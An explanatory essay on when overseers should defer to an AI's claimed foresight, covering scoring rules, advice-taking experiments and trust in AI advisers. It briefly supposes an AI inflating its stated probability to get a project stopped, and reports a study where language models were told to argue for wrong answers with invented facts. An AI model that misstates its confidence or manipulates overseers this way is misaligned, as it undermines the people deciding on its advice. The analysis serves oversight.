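# When Humans Should Defer to an AI's Claimed Foresight

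## Forecasts, track records and what it means to defer

Decision-makers have long taken advice from forecasters, and some now take it from AI systems. Deferring to a forecaster means wholly or partly replacing one's own estimate with the forecaster's. Claimed foresight is an assertion, by an AI or by somebody on its behalf, that the AI predicts better than the overseer, the person or body that decides whether to act on its forecast. The assertion may well be true, but the overseer has to judge whether it is, usually before the outcome is known.

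Suppose a hospital group is two years into replacing its patient-records system. The group's planning AI has read the project's files and tells the director that the project will probably fail, that the director should stop it now, and that the AI can see further ahead than the project's own team. The director had thought the chance of failure was perhaps 30%. Stopping the project would waste two years of work, but continuing might waste four.

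The hospital group is fictional, but people already ask AI systems questions of this kind. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, described asking a commercial forecasting AI about a real philanthropic project to end colds and other respiratory infections. He asked how likely it was that the rate of infection in the United States would halve by 2040. The system estimated 7%, with 212 sources, in an answer that took five minutes and cost $8 in credits.

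### The claim, the argument and the record

The director might rely on the AI's claim to have foresight, the argument it offers, or its record of past forecasts. A single message can contain all three, but they deserve very different treatment.

Some philosophers hold that any assertion gives its hearer at least a little reason to believe it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, leaves that dispute open but points out that what the hearer knows about the speaker can easily outweigh this default. If a passer-by utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters a great deal whether the passer-by is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. When an AI says "I can see further ahead than your team", it is making an assertion about itself. That assertion can hardly serve as the outside evidence needed to support it, because an AI with no foresight could say the same thing as one with excellent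 foresight.

The AI's argument is more useful, at least in part. Suppose the AI adds that the supplier has missed three delivery dates, and that the plan for moving old records across resembles plans that went wrong elsewhere. The director can check the delivery dates in an afternoon, and if they change her mind, she has judged for herself rather than deferred. The comparison with other plans is harder to check. Goldman calls statements within a field of expertise "esoteric" when an outsider cannot assess their truth, and presumes that they make up much of any expert's case. An outsider can still treat the way an expert argues, for instance whether the expert answers every objection, as a weak sign of knowledge. But quick, smooth replies may only reflect debating skill or coaching. The sign is weaker still with language models, which can write fluently for either side of most questions. Harford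 (2026) remarks in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that experts and language models share a talent for plausible self-justification.

That leaves the track record, the full set of a forecaster's past forecasts and their outcomes. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going. He collected checkable predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. In Harford's summary, the experts did barely better than dart-throwing chimps. The director can use a track record without following the AI's reasoning, but she needs enough forecasts that somebody can score.

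### What a single outcome can show

A forecast assigns a probability to a specific event before anyone knows the outcome. "The project will probably fail" is not a forecast because it has no number and no definite event. Suppose the director asks the AI to be more specific, and it gives an 80% probability that no hospital in the group will be using the new system by the end of next year.

If the project goes ahead and succeeds, the AI's forecast may still have been good, because projects with an 80% chance of failure succeed one time in five. A failure would also be compatible with the director's 30%. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

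A single outcome is weak evidence about whose forecast to trust, but such evidence accumulates quickly, so records are worth keeping. If the director initially treats the AI's 80% chance of failure and her own 30% as equally credible, failure is 80/30, or about 2.7, times as probable on the AI's figure as on hers. She should therefore favour the AI's figure by 2.7 to 1 if the project fails. If it succeeds, she should favour her own by 70/20, or 3.5 to 1. If they made the same pair of forecasts for each of ten unrelated projects, and eight failed and two succeeded, multiplying the ratios together would give odds of about 200 to 1 for the AI.

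The share of forecasts that turned out "right" is a poor measure of a forecaster's track record. How impressive an 85% hit rate is depends on the difficulty of the questions, and, as Astral Codex Ten notes, even a perfect one is unimpressive if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A hit rate also counts a forecast of 51% the same as a forecast of 99%.

### Calibration and discrimination

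A forecaster is well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. In the usual example, given in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 30% of the events to which the forecaster assigns a probability of 30% occur in the long run. Discrimination is a separate virtue, which consists of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

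A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between projects that will fail and projects that won't. Suppose that 40 of every 100 large hospital software projects fail, and a forecaster gives every project a 40% chance of failing. Over a long run this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The director learns the base rate, which is useful if she didn't already know it, but she learns nothing that distinguishes her own project from the others. A claim of foresight about a particular project is a claim to discriminate, and good calibration alone does not support it.

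Forecasts can also be informative but poorly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. Rain became steadily more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasts helped distinguish wet occasions from dry ones. Yet it rained only about half the time when the forecast was 80% or higher. Someone who has the record can correct for this fairly easily by reading "90%" as "about 50%", but no such correction can make forecasts informative if they always give the same number.

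### The Brier score

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a single number for the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, it is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{(f_1 - o_1)^2 + (f_2 - o_2)^2 + \cdots + (f_N - o_N)^2}{N}$$

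Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version also counted the error on the event not happening, so its values for yes-or-no events are exactly twice as large.)

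Suppose the hospital group's AI had earlier made five forecasts that a project would fail.

| Project | Forecast of failure | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy stock system | 0.9 | failed (1) | 0.01 |
| Staff rota software | 0.8 | failed (1) | 0.04 |
| Laboratory link | 0.7 | succeeded (0) | 0.49 |
| Payroll change | 0.3 | succeeded (0) | 0.09 |
| Appointment reminders | 0.2 | succeeded (0) | 0.04 |

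The squared differences add up to 0.67, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.134. Two of the five projects failed, so a forecaster who had given each project a 40% chance of failure would have scored 0.24. The AI did better, though nearly three quarters of its total error comes from one project, the laboratory link. Five forecasts are far too few to rely on, since the score would have been 0.054 if that one project had failed.

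The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates a classic result that the score is the sum of two parts. The first is calibration error, the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability occurred. The second is "refinement", the scatter of outcomes around those frequencies, which shrinks as the forecaster gets better at sorting events into likely and unlikely. Other work splits the score into three parts, one of which, "resolution", measures this sorting directly. In the experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), half the cells that participants judged were of the type they were looking for, and anyone who answered 50% every time would have had a resolution of zero.

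In the following example, refinement matters more to the director than calibration error. Of 100 projects, 40 fail. A forecaster who always answers 40% has no calibration error and scores 0.24, all of it refinement. A second forecaster gives 70% to fifty projects, of which 35 fail, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 fail. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.15. A third sorts the projects in the same way but exaggerates, giving 90% where the second gives 70%. This adds 0.02 of calibration error, for a score of 0.17, still much better than 0.24. An overconfident forecaster who can tell projects apart may therefore be more useful than a modest one who cannot, provided that the overseer has the forecaster's record and can correct for the exaggeration.

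Separating calibration from discrimination is meaningless with only five forecasts. Each of the AI's five probabilities appears once, so the observed frequency for each is either 0 or 1, and the whole 0.134 counts as calibration error. A meaningful split requires many forecasts at each probability, or at least within each range of probabilities.

### Why the score rewards honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. It is strictly proper, in the terms of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, if no other report does equally well. The Brier score passes this stricter test. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *q* the probability that it reports. The event happens with probability *p*, for a penalty of (1 − *q*)², and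 otherwise the penalty is *q*². The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is a square, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports 80% has an expected penalty of 0.16. Reporting 100% instead would raise it to 0.20.

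Not every sensible-looking score has this property. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% and only 0.20 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Brier was concerned with this kind of problem in 1950, when forecasters could do better by "playing the system" than by studying the weather. He wrote that under the squared score, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

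The algebra assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. An AI whose best estimate was 50% but which reported 80% would add 0.09 to its expected penalty on that question. If its aim is to get the project stopped, such a small increase would do little to deter it.

### How far to move

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for an estimate, show them somebody else's, and let them revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that they then move:

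$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The director began at 30% and the AI advised 80%. If she ends at 45%, she has moved 15 of a possible 50 points, which is a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight measures only how far she moved, and 0.3 may be far too much for a bad adviser.

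It is also close to what people typically do. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual shift toward advice at around 30%. In the first experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students estimated the dates of historical events, saw another student's estimate for each, and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. They gave the other student's estimate a mean weight of 0.27, and even that small shift cut their average error from 56 years to 45.

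Individual responses vary widely around an average like this. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) cite four earlier experiments in which people picked one of the two estimates in close to half of cases, took the midpoint in about a fifth, and settled on some other mixture in the rest. The midpoint is the best choice if the two estimators are equally good and err independently. If one is better, its estimate should get more weight as the gap between them grows.

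The director can adjust her estimate by degrees, but she must either stop the project or let it run. Suppose she would stop it only if she thought failure was more than 60% likely. Averaging her estimate with the AI's gives 55%, so the project continues, just as it would have if she had ignored the AI. The AI's advice changes her decision only if she gives it a weight above 0.6, about twice the usual weight.

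She might also defer only within a particular field. Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who has many true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions there. On that view, a good record of forecasting elections gives the AI little authority on hospital software. The restriction is reasonable but easy to abuse. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, asked two forecasting AIs about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause to which his movement had committed money and effort. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, then conceded that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview. An overseer who defines the field before seeing the forecast avoids the suspicion that she excluded a question because she disliked the answer.

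### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of the history of AI, an overseer could dismiss a machine's claim to superior foresight without much thought. That became harder in the summer of 2026, when Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", Tetlock's name for a group of unusually accurate human forecasters. But that comparison relies on human performance extrapolated from 2024 data, and *AI forecasting in 2026* points to another leaderboard on which professional forecasters still lead individual bots.

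Cost matters about as much as accuracy. Consulting human superforecasters takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions do it, and only for a few questions. An AI forecast costs $8 and takes five minutes, so a director could request one for every project. Astral Codex Ten expects that if the systems keep improving, smart businesses will consult them before starting a new product line.

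## How confidence and claimed expertise move people who take advice

A director who asks an AI about every project must decide each time how much weight to give its answer. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision for decades, mostly with human advisers, and have found that accuracy explains only part of an adviser's influence. An expert label, a confident manner, or agreement with what people already thought can also sway them, especially when they never learn who was right.

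### The judge-adviser experiment

Researchers call the usual procedure the judge-adviser system, where the "judge" is the participant who receives the advice. Wang and Du (2018) ran a typical version in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* Fifty people looked at six photographs of a glass filled with coins and estimated the number of coins in each. They then saw the same photographs again, with their first estimate and a figure from "an adviser" about whom they knew nothing else. The adviser's figure was always 20% away from the true number. They then gave a second estimate, with a small prize for getting close. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 0.24.

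The procedure requires people to give their first estimate before they see the advice. Afterward, neither they nor anyone else can easily tell what they would have thought without it. The hospital director can measure how far the AI moved her only because she settled on 30% before reading its message.

The measure has a known flaw. Some participants move away from the advice, and Bailey and colleagues note that experimenters usually record this as a weight of zero, as if the person had ignored the adviser. This raises the average weight slightly.

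### What a description of the adviser does

Researchers usually give the figure of around 30% quoted earlier, but Bailey and colleagues found a somewhat higher average of 39% when they pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. What experimenters told participants about the adviser best predicted how much weight they gave the advice. People moved 32% of the way toward advisers whose description suggested low quality, such as novices, 37% toward advisers described neutrally, often as another participant, and 48% toward advisers who sounded good, such as experts. The age, gender and culture of the person taking the advice made no detectable difference.

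The range is surprisingly narrow. People still moved a third of the way toward the advice when they had reason to think the adviser poor, and less than half of the way when they had reason to think the adviser better than themselves. The true range may be even narrower, because studies that found little effect of advice may have gone unpublished. A standard correction for such missing studies lowers the figure for advisers described as good from 48% to 41%, and the other two figures by only a few points.

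Bailey and colleagues conclude that people responded to the perceived quality of advice and not to its actual quality, but their evidence that actual quality didn't matter is weak. They could tell whether the advice was accurate for only 35% of the effect sizes, so they left accuracy out of the analysis that compared the predictors with one another. In a study by Wang and Du, participants gave a weight of 0.51 to an adviser introduced as trained and capable, and 0.20 to one introduced as untrained and average. But the "expert" also gave better advice, which was closer to the participants' own estimates. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for that closeness, but the label and the quality of the advice still varied together.

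Few of these tasks were forecasts. Participants mostly estimated facts that could be looked up, such as the distance between two cities, the calories in a meal or the date of a historical event. When the adviser's description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on factual questions and 55% on questions that Bailey and colleagues classed as subjective or uncertain. That second class also includes ratings of doctors, a choice of car, and young children deciding how much to feed some animals, so the 55% is not a figure for forecasts alone. The five samples that forecast stock prices moved 27% to 42% of the way, much as people did on factual questions.

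### Why people hold back

People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward an adviser's, even when they have no reason to think the adviser's judgment is worse than theirs. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, but none is complete.

One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their own number and adjust too little. But Wang and Du cite experiments in which people underweighted advice even when they received it before they saw the question, and so had no number of their own to start from. Anchoring also doesn't fit the habit, described earlier, of keeping one's own estimate unchanged on some questions and adopting the adviser's on others.

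People also know their own reasons and rarely know the adviser's, so their own estimate seems better supported. This is plausible for the hospital director, who remembers every meeting behind her 30%. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people also discount advice about unfamiliar situations, where they have hardly any reasons of their own.

Wang and Du favour an explanation that combines people's confidence in themselves with their distrust of the adviser. In their coin experiment, ratings of the two together accounted for about half of the variation in how much weight people gave the advice. Blurring the photographs for some participants made them less sure of themselves, and they gave the advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for people who saw clear pictures. The blurring is better evidence than the ratings because the experimenters controlled it. Participants rated their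 trust only after revising their estimates, so some may have rated the adviser poorly to match a decision they had already made.

Underweighting advice may also be more reasonable than it looks. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments by taking more advice, but argues that they bring habits from everyday life, where trusting too much can do them serious harm. An adviser in a coin-counting experiment has nothing to gain from the participant's answer, whereas an adviser outside the laboratory may well want a particular outcome, such as having a project stopped.

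### Does confidence pay?

Advisers can try to overcome this reluctance by sounding sure. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) introduced the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy. In its three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that each of a series of fictional stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whom they thought more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, credited with more correct predictions.

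In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two advisers predicted the same direction for every stock, and both were right on 18 of 24. The overconfident adviser added 15 percentage points to the stated confidence, saying 80% where the other said 65%.

The Brier score penalizes this exaggeration. If a stock has a 65% chance of rising, an adviser who reports 65% can expect a penalty of 0.2275, and one who reports 80% can expect 0.25. An adviser who knew nothing about the stock could get the same 0.25 by answering 50%. But a student who goes through the stocks one at a time sees that the overconfident adviser's number was closer to the outcome on all 18 correct calls and further away on only six.

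Under the rival view, the calibration hypothesis, people reward confidence only until they can check it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave participants hypothetical eyewitness testimony that turned out to contain an error. The error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. People favoured the witness who had been confident when right and hesitant when wrong, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. In both studies, the witnesses described past events rather than making forecasts.

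On both accounts, people prefer the more confident adviser when they don't know the advisers' records. The accounts differ only once outcomes are available. On the calibration hypothesis, an overconfident adviser should then lose people's trust, yet Price and Stone's students saw outcomes and still preferred that adviser. Sah and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how easily people could check an adviser's calibration. It is easy to judge a witness caught in one plain error, but noticing that someone's probabilities run 15 points too high over 24 stocks takes work, and Price and Stone's students apparently had no financial incentive to do it.

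### When outcomes are free, missing or for sale

Sah and colleagues tested this by separately varying the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy and whether feedback was available. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs. This was not forecasting either, but they answered in probabilities, spreading 100% across fourteen ten-pound bands, and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. They then saw which band an adviser favoured and how confident the adviser was, and could revise their answers. The experimenters told participants that the advisers had seen full-body pictures, while participants saw only heads and shoulders.

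In the first study, 184 people each had one of four advisers. Confident advisers averaged 95% confidence and unsure ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the right weight band, inaccurate ones always missed by two to four bands, and participants learned the true weight each time. For the next five, all advisers gave correct advice without stating their confidence, and participants got no feedback. Participants then rated their adviser's credibility.

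Confidence raised the credibility of accurate advisers and lowered that of inaccurate ones, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. Accurate advisers got a credibility rating of 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were unsure, while inaccurate advisers got 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were unsure. Participants also moved further toward accurate advice, giving it a weight of 0.84, compared with 0.54 for inaccurate advice. Confidence had no significant effect on this weight.

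The design made bad advisers very easy to spot. If an adviser's stated 95% confidence were accurate, five misses in a row would happen about one time in three million. Few overseers will get such clear evidence against a forecaster.

The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, kept the four kinds of adviser and varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser had been. Some were told after each photograph, some were never told, and some could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. The table gives the average weight participants put on the advice.

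| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | not given | not given |

When feedback was free, advisers' accuracy significantly affected how much weight participants gave their advice, but their confidence did not. Once again, confident advisers who were wrong had the lowest credibility, at 2.39, compared with 2.98 for unsure advisers who were wrong. Without feedback, the pattern reversed. Participants could not tell good advisers from bad ones and moved almost all the way toward the confident ones. When participants could buy feedback, confidence again significantly affected the weight they gave advice, but accuracy did not.

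More worryingly, participants reported reservations about confident advisers they could not check, but followed their advice anyway. Without feedback, they rated confident advisers 3.54 for credibility, compared with 4.41 for confident, accurate advisers when they could see the results. Yet confident, accurate advisers influenced them about as much in both cases, with weights of 0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it. An overseer who feels cautious about a forecast may therefore be relying on it more than she thinks.

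Participants also checked the wrong advisers, buying feedback less often when the adviser was confident. Only 44% of those who could buy feedback ever did, including 35% of those with a confident adviser and 53% of those with an unsure one. Over the five photographs, participants bought feedback an average of 0.63 times when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unsure. Buying seldom may have been sensible, since feedback was expensive and arrived only after the final estimate for that photograph. But the price was the same for both kinds of adviser, so it does not explain the difference.

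People who bought gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.91 and inaccurate ones 0.50, and confidence no longer affected them. Those who never bought gave confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42. People chose whether to buy, so buyers may have been more careful to begin with, and the purchase may not explain the whole difference.

### An unsure manner and a stated probability

An honest forecaster may not need to hide uncertainty to be heard. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested this in 11 experiments in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events. They separated the adviser's manner from the content of the advice, which earlier work had tended to mix. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers said "I am not sure, but" before predicting that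 the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game. Others put the uncertainty into the forecast itself, giving a 57% chance of a Cubs win or a range for the total points in a basketball game.

Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were not sure, but not for giving probabilities or ranges. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception was that people disliked a confident adviser who added the word "probably".

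This result can hold alongside the confidence heuristic because the comparisons are different. Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction, while Price and Stone compared a moderate probability with an exaggerated one. A forecaster may lose nothing by giving a probability and still gain by exaggerating it.

Gaertig and Simmons later measured whether people act on uncertain advice as well as approve of it, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...* (2023). They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants in total. In one, in July 2020, participants forecast how many people in the United States would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. Some saw only a statistical model's best guess, such as 146,000. Others also saw a confidence interval, which is a range with a stated probability of containing the answer. They were told there was a 95% chance that the number would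 fall between 140,000 and 158,000. (The actual number was 152,870.) In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more inclined to follow advice that came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Ten studies asked about upcoming sports results, one about COVID-19 deaths, and one about how an earlier group had answered a survey, which was not a forecast.

Showing the interval had a small effect on the weight people gave the advice, usually about three percentage points. In the COVID-19 study, the average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.52. Most of the benefit came from people whose own estimates lay outside the interval and who could now see that they were probably far off. Both groups responded reasonably, with the weight rising from 0.49 to 0.56 among people outside the interval and falling from 0.43 to 0.37 among those already inside it.

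In one baseball study, the experimenters gave some participants a sensible forecast and others the same forecast with a random error added. People followed the good advice more often, but adding an interval raised the appeal of both kinds by about the same amount. In the survey study, a 75% interval worked as well as a wider 95% one. People seem to credit an adviser for acknowledging uncertainty without looking hard at how much, or whether it is the right amount. An AI that gives ranges with its forecasts will probably be a little more persuasive, even if the ranges are meaningless.

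### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, propose that people who get no outside feedback work out whom to trust by comparing advice with their own opinions. The more certain I am of my answer, the more certain I can be that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, so disagreement should lower my trust in that adviser much more when I am sure than when I am guessing.

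This is a reasonable method under the right conditions. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{rate of agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 60% adviser on 54% of questions and with a 90% adviser on 66%, so a 30-point gap in accuracy produces only a 12-point gap in agreement. If the judge is only guessing, with *a* at 50%, every adviser agrees half the time and the judge can't use agreement to tell good advisers from bad ones. The judge can recover some of the lost information by giving more weight to the questions they felt sure about.

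The first experiment, which their 2018 preprint describes in detail, tested perception rather than forecasting. Forty-six volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. The volunteers then heard a recorded adviser choose a side, saying either "I'm sure" or "I think", and answered again. The four advisers differed in how often they were right and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Half of the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Both groups came to favour the accurate and well-calibrated advisers.

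In that experiment the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Pescetelli and Yeung removed this independence in two further experiments, and trust became distorted as their theory predicts. Without feedback, people overrate advisers who share their mistakes. Under the formula, an adviser who copies the 70% judge's answers agrees every time and looks perfect, while the independent 90% adviser agrees on only 66% of questions and looks mediocre.

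People who read the same reports and hold the same assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. The hospital's AI has read the project's files, many of which the director's staff wrote. If those files understate a problem, the AI and the staff may agree and both be wrong.

### An overseer who sees no outcomes

Overseers are often in the same position as the participants without feedback. The hospital director must decide now, and nobody will know for another year whether the new system is in use. Sah and colleagues observe that the predictions of political candidates and management consultants are often too vague, too heavily qualified or too distant to check, and in those conditions confident talk may benefit the speaker.

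The effect could be large enough to change her decision. She would stop the project only if she gave the AI a weight above 0.6. At the 0.60 participants without feedback gave to unsure advisers, she would end at exactly 60% and let the project continue. At the 0.93 they gave to confident advisers, she would end at 76.5% and stop it, even though the advice is equally accurate in both cases.

Those weights on advice should not be applied unchanged to a hospital. The participants, mostly students, were guessing strangers' body weights for a chance at a prize, and they had good reason to defer because they believed the adviser had seen a better picture. This probably explains why they gave even unsure advisers so much more weight than the usual 30% or 40%. An AI that claims to see further ahead than the project team invites the same deference, but without an experimenter to vouch for the claim.

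Agreement could also lead her to trust the AI too little. If she trusts it because it has usually confirmed what she thought, she will trust it least when it contradicts something she feels sure of. Sometimes that distrust will be justified. But real foresight is most valuable when it contradicts her beliefs, and without outcomes to check, she can't tell it from an ordinary mistake.

She can insist on a probability, since Gaertig and Simmons's experiments suggest that an adviser loses nothing by giving one, and she can ignore the adviser's tone. She can also investigate advisers who sound confident, not just those who sound doubtful. An adviser who claims 95% confidence but is right half the time will miss ten times as often as one who is right 95% of the time, so even one miss is strong evidence of overconfidence, while a miss by an adviser who claimed only 30% shows very little. If she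 has time to look up only a few of the AI's past forecasts, she will learn more from the confident ones.

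## How people respond when the predictor is an AI

In nearly all of those experiments, the adviser was a person or participants thought it was. The director might defer more to an AI because she expects it to be better informed and less biased than her staff, or defer less because she doubts that it understands hospitals. Researchers have studied both reactions for more than twenty years, first with statistical formulas and lately with chat assistants. Only some of this work involves forecasts. Much of it uses trivia, reasoning puzzles or games, which experimenters can score immediately.

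### Aversion and appreciation

The older dispute was about whether people prefer human or machine judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often chose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, even after watching the algorithm do better. When both made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster. Some control over the result seems to reduce this aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that, in forecasting tasks that rewarded accuracy, people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

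Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite, that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. They suggest that the evidence for distrust of algorithms had always been mixed. Some of it came from matters of taste, where people trusted friends over algorithms to recommend books, films and jokes. Some came from medicine, where people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer.

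Later reviewers mostly concluded that whether people favour AI depends on the task. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, in which people favoured AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in predicting a product's sales. Jackson Lu, a co-author, stresses in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions have to hold. In another meta-analysis, of 440 effect sizes from 76,142 consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a slight aversion to AI on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

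On Lu's account, the director will welcome an AI forecast if she sees her project as one of many similar projects, and resist it if she thinks her hospitals are a special case.

### Reading an AI's track record

If people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, an AI should earn less trust than a person with the same record of hits and misses. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) tested this with 900 online participants, of whom 810 were analysed after the fastest and slowest were dropped. Each participant saw 24 records, each a row of eight successes and failures, and decided whether to "count on" the next outcome being a success. Three groups saw identical records but were told different things about where they came from. One group was told they came from an AI model predicting share prices, another from a person doing the same, and the third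 from rolls of dice.

Half of the records contained five or six successes and the other half two or three. Participants counted on the next outcome more often after the better records, by 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The five-point gap between human and AI was not significant in a simple comparison of the two groups, but it was in a regression that used every decision. In the same regression, people were slightly more willing to count on the AI than on the human after a record of mostly failures, the reverse of what algorithm aversion predicts.

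Participants also treated streaks from the AI much as they treated streaks from a person. With dice, they were less likely to expect another success if the earlier ones had come late in the sequence, as if the luck were about to run out. With both the AI and the human forecaster, the timing made almost no difference on average.

Finally, the experimenters told participants how well they had done and let them choose an AI or a human source for one last record. About four in five people who had seen only dice chose the AI. Of those who had been judging the AI's records, 65% stayed with it after good results and 47% after bad ones. Herold and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and human groups in how feedback affected whether people stayed with their source.

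These results suggest that people will use an AI's record if they see it, but not that they use it well. Someone guessing share prices by tossing a coin would get at least five out of eight right 36% of the time, so a record that short is weak evidence of skill. Participants also saw only outcomes, and never read a forecast or heard the forecaster defend it.

### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

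An AI that claims foresight will usually do so in conversation and give reasons. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how much an adviser's track record matters in such conversations. In each of four experiments, people first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

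The adviser was usually a language model secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer, inventing facts if necessary. On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one did each half the time. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The main measure was how often participants then switched to its answer.

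In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. The second used the same procedure with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The third randomly assigned 420 students to either learn the answers or not. It also made the assistant's task much harder, because the fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant had to talk them out of an answer they rightly felt sure of.

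| Fifth question | Feedback | Adopted the helpful assistant's answer | Adopted the unhelpful assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were least sure of (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were least sure of (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were surest of, and right about (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were surest of, and right about (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

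With feedback, people relied on the assistant more if it had been right. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times running was as persuasive as one that had been right four times running. (The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant.)

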